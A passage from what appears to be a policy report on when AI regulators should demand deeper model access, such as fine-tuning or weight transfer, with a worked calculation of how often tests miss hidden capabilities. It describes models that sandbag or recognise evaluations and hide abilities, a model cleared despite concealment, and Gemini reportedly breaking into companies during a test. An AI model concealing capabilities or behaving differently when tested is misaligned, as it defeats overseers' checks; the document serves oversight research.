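Embedded evaluators also depend on the companies that admit them. Anthropic chose its own evaluators and sorts them into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic also pays for the work directly. A group of evaluators has published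 an open letter against such commercial ties. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies have given it access and computing credits. A regulator can avoid part of this problem by choosing the evaluators itself and ordering the company to admit them.

### What only a copy provides

Three reasons for a transfer remain after all these steps.

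Outside testers may depend on the developer for access. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access during its six weeks, and it may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. A regulator with legal powers can order the access and fine a company that refuses. But a company could still appear to comply while, for example, serving the regulator's account a weaker model. For a model already on sale, the regulator could detect this by buying ordinary access under another name and comparing the answers.

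A copy of the weights still requires some trust, because the company supplies the file and the regulator has to check, again by comparing answers, that it holds the model customers use. The need for independence therefore justifies a transfer mainly when the regulator has evidence that the company has tampered with or obstructed tests. Without that evidence, the argument is only that the company might cheat, which applies to every company.

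Another reason is secrecy. Prompts sent through an interface pass through the developer's servers, and a developer that saw the test questions could train the next model on them. Some tests may also contain information that a government will not share with a private company, such as details of nuclear weapons. The Commission can require a provider to switch off logging, but it may be unable to confirm that the provider has done so.

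Two technical alternatives may eventually weaken this reason for transferring the weights. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. In principle, a developer could load the weights into one and a regulator could load the tests, and neither would see the other's material. Zero-knowledge proofs could let a company show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data behind it. Charnock and colleagues think that both need to become more efficient on very large computations and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale. Enclaves also require all the parties to be online at the same time. For now, a secret test of a frontier model is probably the strongest case for a copy, provided the regulator can explain why the test has to be secret and why evaluators could not run it on their own hardware at the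 company's premises.

The last reason for a transfer is that no service supports the method an evaluator needs. Many methods are unsupported today, including training a chosen handful of weights and adding noise to all of them. But the developer's engineers might be able to run such a method in an afternoon, using a program from an evaluator on site. To justify a transfer on this ground, a regulator would have to name a test that cannot run on the developer's machines even with its staff's help. None of the experiments in the table above meets that condition.

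### The security cost of access

Each step towards the weights gives outsiders something an attacker would want. A helpful-only model will assist a hacker as readily as a tester. Charnock and colleagues warn that fine-tuning data and ways around a model's safeguards could help attackers if they leaked, and that evaluators who work with several companies could inadvertently carry one company's methods to another. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Access to activations and gradients might let an evaluator reconstruct some of the weights, so it carries part of the risk of transferring them.

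Thieves already target evaluators. In August 2026, METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers found a web application that one of its researchers had built with AI help and that a login flaw had left open to the internet. They stole a key to publicly available models and spent about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks. METR did not notice at first, partly because its normal work also uses a lot of computing and partly because the credits were free.

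The second attack, in May, is more relevant to regulators. After a tip-off, METR learned that hackers were probing its systems and trying to trick its staff. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. During the same period, a bug in METR's public viewer for test transcripts exposed a database that by mistake contained some output from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes that the attackers never discovered it and that nobody outside took sensitive data in either incident. It has since separated its public systems from its internal ones, hired a head of security and expanded its monitoring.

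These were near misses at an organisation that already took precautions. METR (2026) had described its confidentiality policy that February, which uses six levels of secrecy to restrict who knows what. An evaluator with fewer resources might have done worse. Both accounts come from METR, which showed the August post to some of the companies it works with before publishing it, though it says only minor wording changed.

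Testing can also endanger people who have nothing to do with the model. Willison (2026) relays a report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test run by the security company Irregular. Irregular was also involved in similar incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed. A regulator that ran its own copy of a model would have to contain it without the developer's monitoring, which may be the only other safeguard in cases like these.

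Supporters of wider access reply that other industries handle comparable secrets. Charnock and colleagues list accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each evaluator needs, records of who opened which file, non-disclosure agreements, and guarded rooms on the company's premises. They acknowledge that setting up these safeguards would take staff time, but conclude that companies can probably manage both that and the risk to their secrets. The argument is convincing for interfaces and on-site work, where the weights stay on the developer's servers.

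It is weaker for a transfer, because METR could cancel the stolen key, but nobody can cancel a stolen copy of a model. When reporters asked in May how the Commission would secure the access OpenAI was offering, its spokesman said only that it would take the necessary precautions, according to The Decoder. A regulator asking for weights would need a better answer. It could keep its copy on machines with no outside connection in a building it controls, which would make theft much harder. But a frontier model needs a lot of specialised hardware to run, and a regulator that rented it from a cloud provider would have to trust another company with the weights.

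## How strong the evidence must be, with a worked calculation

Every form of deeper access has drawbacks, and a copy of the weights has the most serious ones. To decide whether deeper access is justified, a regulator needs some idea how likely a model is to have a dangerous capability when no prompt test has revealed one. That depends on how often such tests miss a capability and how much reason the regulator had to suspect one beforehand.

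### Three grades of evidence

The weakest evidence comes from general studies showing that query testing can fail, such as Casper and colleagues' survey and AISI's blind test, in which a skilled team cleared a model that was hiding its abilities. These studies are equally relevant to every company's model.

Results on related models are more specific. A related model might be the previous version, a copy saved earlier in training, or an open model whose developer suppressed a skill in the same way. If a company says it used representation rerouting to remove hazardous biology knowledge, its model deserves more suspicion than most, because tampering restored most of what that method had removed from Llama. But closely related models can behave differently, as Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 did when a prompt mentioned a benchmark.

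The strongest evidence comes from the model itself. For example, a new model might be worse at hacking than its predecessor but better at everything else. The regulator should first ask the company why, since the company may have filtered hacking out of the training data or trained the model to refuse.

A model's statement that it recognises a test is a weaker sign, because recognition can raise or lower a score and the model may not mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B built for research on this unmentioned recognition. It prints a section sign (§) during evaluations, a marker that ordinary models lack.

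A jump in score after light training is the most informative sign, but a regulator needs a fine-tuning service or the company's own results to see it.

There is no accepted threshold for how much of this evidence is enough. Charnock and colleagues, who drew up the scale of access levels, did not specify what level of risk should entitle evaluators to deeper access, leaving that for future work.

### Whether general studies are enough on their own

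The best argument for relying on general studies is that good concealment leaves no signs. The blue team in AISI's test found nothing suspicious in the transcripts of Cedar, the model it cleared. If a regulator could act only on signs in the model itself, it would be least able to inspect the models that hid their abilities best.

Other industries also demand strong evidence without suspecting a particular product. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writes that early drug approvals treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After thalidomide and other failures, regulators began to require trials large enough to detect such harm. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, draw a similar lesson from safety-critical engineering, that black-box tests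 of behaviour alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment decision.

The main argument against relying on general studies is that they apply equally to every model. In Kaur's analysis, a result that is equally likely whether a model is dangerous or harmless is no evidence about that model. An argument based on general studies also sets no limit on access, since it would still apply after a transfer of the weights.

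General studies are therefore a reasonable basis for a rule, set in advance, that requires modest access, such as fine-tuning on the developer's machines, to every model above some level of capability. They are a poor basis for singling out one company or demanding a copy of the weights.

### The calculation

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and that its prompt test never gives a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability and 800 would not. If the test catches half of the dangerous ones, the other 100 pass along with the 800 harmless ones. A model that passes therefore has a 100 in 900 chance of being dangerous, or 11.1%. In general,

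chance after a clean result = (p × m) / (p × m + 1 − p)

where p is the chance before the test and m is the miss rate.

Suppose the regulator also runs a fine-tuning test that catches 90% of dangerous models, gives no false alarms and fails independently of the prompt test.

| Dangerous models that the prompt test catches | Chance of the capability after a clean prompt test | Chance that fine-tuning then finds it | Chance left if fine-tuning is also clean |
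|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 15% | 2.0% |

If the prompt test catches 90% of dangerous models, a regulator that ordered fine-tuning after every clean result would find a dangerous model about once in 46 orders. If the test catches half, the regulator would find one once in 10 orders. The case for escalation therefore depends mainly on what share of dangerous models the test misses.

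The table also supports the company's usual reply that the prompting should be improved first. Raising the prompt test's success rate from 50% to 90% would lower the remaining chance from 11.1% to 2.4%, which is most of the reduction that fine-tuning offers. Scaffolding may achieve some of this improvement, as it did for Sheshadri and colleagues on all but the hardest models.

The result depends on the 20% starting figure, which is an assumption. If a test catches half of dangerous models, a clean result lowers a starting chance of 2% to 1%, but lowers a starting chance of 50% only to 33%. Evidence about related models helps the regulator choose the starting figure, and signs in the model itself change it. Suppose a sign appears in 60% of models that hide a capability and 20% of harmless ones. Finding it triples the odds, which would raise the 11.1% chance that remains after a clean result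 to 27%. If the sign also appeared in 50% of harmless models, finding it would raise the chance only to 13%. General studies do not change the starting figure for any particular model, but they help estimate the miss rate, which determines how reassuring a clean result is.

Barrett and colleagues tried this kind of reasoning when they reviewed a safety case from Google DeepMind, but decided not to publish numbers because they found that the likelihoods were highly subjective and that the pieces of evidence overlapped. The same problems apply here, so a regulator should present its result as a range and show which assumption affects it most.

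### What happens when the assumptions fail

Fine-tuning can give false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, it raised the scores of some honest models as well as those of the sandbaggers. Suppose fine-tuning wrongly flags 20% of harmless models. A clean result would still lower the chance from 11.1% to 1.5%. But a positive result would raise it only to 36%, though it would be conclusive if there were no false alarms. A regulator therefore needs a comparison model before it acts on a jump in score.

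The two tests may also fail on the same models. Of the 200 dangerous models in the example, the prompt test misses 100 and fine-tuning misses 20. If those 20 are all among the 100, then 20 of the 820 models that pass both tests (2.4%) are dangerous, twice the figure for independent tests. Kaur gives a general reason to expect some overlap. If a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that someone is testing it, further tests mostly show that same strategy, which limits how much the tests can reveal together.

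More prompts help much only when a dangerous model would fail often. Kaur compares a model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100 with one that does so half as often. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, cuts the odds that a regulator is dealing with the worse model by a factor of about 14. If the regulator initially thought there was a 20% chance of this, the chance would fall below 2%. If the worse model fails on only 1 prompt in 1,000, and the better one still fails half as often, the chance falls only to 16%.

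Kaur's remedy is a test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones. If a test campaign draws out harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one campaign that finds no harm provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 1-in-1,000 case. A campaign that draws out harm from 90% of both provides no evidence about whether a model is dangerous. These figures are illustrations, and Kaur's formulas assume that the trials are roughly independent.

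### Estimating the miss rate

A regulator cannot measure the miss rate on commercial models because their true abilities are unknown. Waiting for natural failures does not work well either. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of audits that try to catch damage by AI agents, found that more capable models caused damage on fewer tasks, which left too few cases for a reliable miss rate. Opus 4.6 had 224 chances to cause damage on additional tasks and caused none.

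Planted-capability models avoid both problems. The regulator, or an institute working for it, would take models similar to the one under suspicion and hide a relevant ability in some of them, keeping a password that unlocks it. It would also include models with nothing hidden, to count false alarms. A team that did not know which models had a hidden ability would test them all with the access, time and tools of a real evaluation. The miss rate is the share of models with a hidden ability that the team clears.

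A perfect record does not prove that the miss rate is zero. If the true rate is m, the chance of missing none of n independent models is (1 − m)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, a shortcut that Hanley and Lippman-Hand described for medical research in 1983.

| Planted models tested, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate | Chance of the capability after a clean prompt test, at that rate |
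|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 6.1% |
| 29 | 10% | 2.4% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.25% |

The last column starts from the same 20% suspicion. A company whose testers caught all ten planted models still cannot rule out a 6% chance that its new model is dangerous. To bring the upper bound on the miss rate down to 5%, the testers would have to catch all of 59 planted models, or all but one of 93. AISI's blind test had only two sandbagging models in its final game, and the blue team missed one of them in each phase, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

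The formula also assumes that each planted model is an independent trial. Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 models are nearly enough for the 5% bound, but they all derive from one original model and have only 14 quirks among them. A team that finds a quirk in one version is more likely to find it in the others, so the 56 models count as fewer than 56 trials, perhaps as few as 14.

### Why planted models can mislead

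Testers may find planted models easier to catch than models that learned to hide something through ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 planted models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An AI agent compared each model's activations with those of the model it came from and could usually tell what the planted training had been about, even from activations on unrelated text. Ordinary training on varied data would leave much fainter traces.

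Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Four techniques for reading activations gave very different results depending on the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real tendency might arise. They were generally much harder to find in models trained to imitate other models with planted quirks.

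These models had only about a billion weights, and the study tested tools that read internals, not prompting or fine-tuning for hidden skills. Its results are a reason to distrust a low miss rate for probes, but they are weak evidence about the miss rate for fine-tuning.

Planted models can also be harder to catch, as AISI's deliberately resistant sandbaggers were. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* adds that these models may have learned to underperform as a reflex, without internally representing that they are doing so. A model that did represent its own concealment might be easier to catch, either with probes or by getting it to admit the concealment under questioning.

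These errors can favour the regulator's case. A red team that trains a model to resist prompting raises the miss rate for prompts, and fine-tuning may remove password locks more easily than it would remove real concealment. Both effects make fine-tuning look better, compared with prompting, than it may be on a commercial model. Traces left by narrow training make access to internals look better in the same way. A company would be right to object if the regulator relied on only one kind of planted model.

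A better estimate would use several planting methods and report each result separately. Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool found the quirk in about 85% of runs on models trained with invented documents, but in only 31% on models trained with conversations. If a capability test varied as much, the chance that the model has the capability despite a clean result would range from about 4% to 15%. The regulator could then argue about which method best resembles the company's training, which is more useful than arguing about an average.

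The planted models also need checking. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a planted model should show the intended behaviour reliably and remain about as capable as the original. Its table of earlier work lists the study by Marks and colleagues as reporting only how often the behaviour appeared. A planted model that had lost general ability would be a poor test, because a team might catch it just by noticing the loss.

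### Who should have to prove what

In industries such as nuclear power, the operator has to argue that its system is safe. Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that a safety case assumes a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. They favour this approach for the most dangerous AI systems mainly because developers know more about their models than regulators do, and have more staff and expertise. Few companies build these systems, and those that do can also afford the work.

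*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a stricter version. Developers would have to list the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and justify each one to independent experts. If a justification was inadequate, development would stop. This would help in access disputes because the company could not cite a prompt test that found no dangerous ability as evidence of safety until it had explained why the test would have found one.

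Developers may be unable to meet the burden. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to show adequate elicitation when the risk is misuse by people, if evaluators get more access than the public does. They say it is currently unclear how anyone could show it for a system that might act on its own. Their rule could therefore require every company to halt, including those with harmless models.

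Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case limits the risk of an event that kills 1,000 people or more to a one-in-ten-million chance per year. In the calculation above, two clean tests leave a 1.2% chance that the model has the capability, which is more than 100,000 times higher. The two figures measure different things, since a capability may never cause a disaster, but with a gap this large the developer would also need evidence about safeguards and about who can use the model to meet the limit.

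*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that a developer writing a safety case is likely to look for evidence that supports it, and recommends deliberately searching for facts that would defeat the argument. Barrett and colleagues did this for Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it, working mostly from published material. They found that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use. They also noted that there was no proof that the model had not sandbagged.

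That review suggests that a regulator can challenge a company's argument without any access to the model, but it also shows that doing so takes a lot of work. Buhl and colleagues list further drawbacks of relying on safety cases: review depends on the regulator's judgment, regulators may accept weak cases, and officials who depend on industry for information may become too sympathetic to it.

There are also good reasons to put the burden of proof on the regulator. It compels the access, and its choice of the kind of access creates the security risk. In the EU, it must justify its demand. A company cannot easily prove that a regulator does not need its weights, just as it cannot prove that its model has no hidden ability.

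The most workable way to divide the burden of proof is by who holds the information. The developer should have to show how good its own tests are, because only it knows which prompts, tools and budgets it used. If it has not measured its miss rate, the regulator could assume a high one, such as 50%, until the developer shows otherwise with planted models. This would give developers a reason to measure it. The regulator should have to show that the access it wants would work and that nothing less would. If a developer doesn't report its miss rate, that could then justify fine-tuning the model on the developer's own machines, but not a transfer of weights.

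### What the regulator's file should contain

The file should begin with a precise statement of its scope. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind's argument covered only the language model or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it, or what decision it was meant to support. A regulator should specify the version it tested, which tools and filters were switched on, and when the evidence expires, for example at the next major update.

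| Claim | What the file would contain | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries could have missed a dangerous capability | The prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts; the suspected cause of the miss; the miss rate on planted models, with its upper bound; any signs in the model itself | Scores were still rising when the testers stopped |
| The capability would matter | The harm in question; who could reach the skill, and how; scores for models that anyone can download | An open-weight model already does as well |
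| The access demanded would reveal it | The method's record on planted and honest models; a plan for repeated runs, a comparison model and tasks outside the training data | Honest models gain as much as the ones hiding something |
| Nothing less would | A comparison with each lesser step; the company's offers and what happened when the regulator tried them | The company could run the same test on its own machines |

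The file should show the probability calculation with low, middle and high values for both the starting suspicion and the miss rate. If the remaining chance is worrying only when both are at their high values, the regulator should measure the miss rate better before it demands more access. The file should also record evidence that weakens the regulator's case, such as a fine-tuning run that produced no gain, because a judge who later learned it had been left out would have reason to doubt the rest.

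A demand for weights needs two more documents, one describing a test that evaluators cannot run on the company's machines and one explaining how the copy will be stored securely and deleted afterwards.
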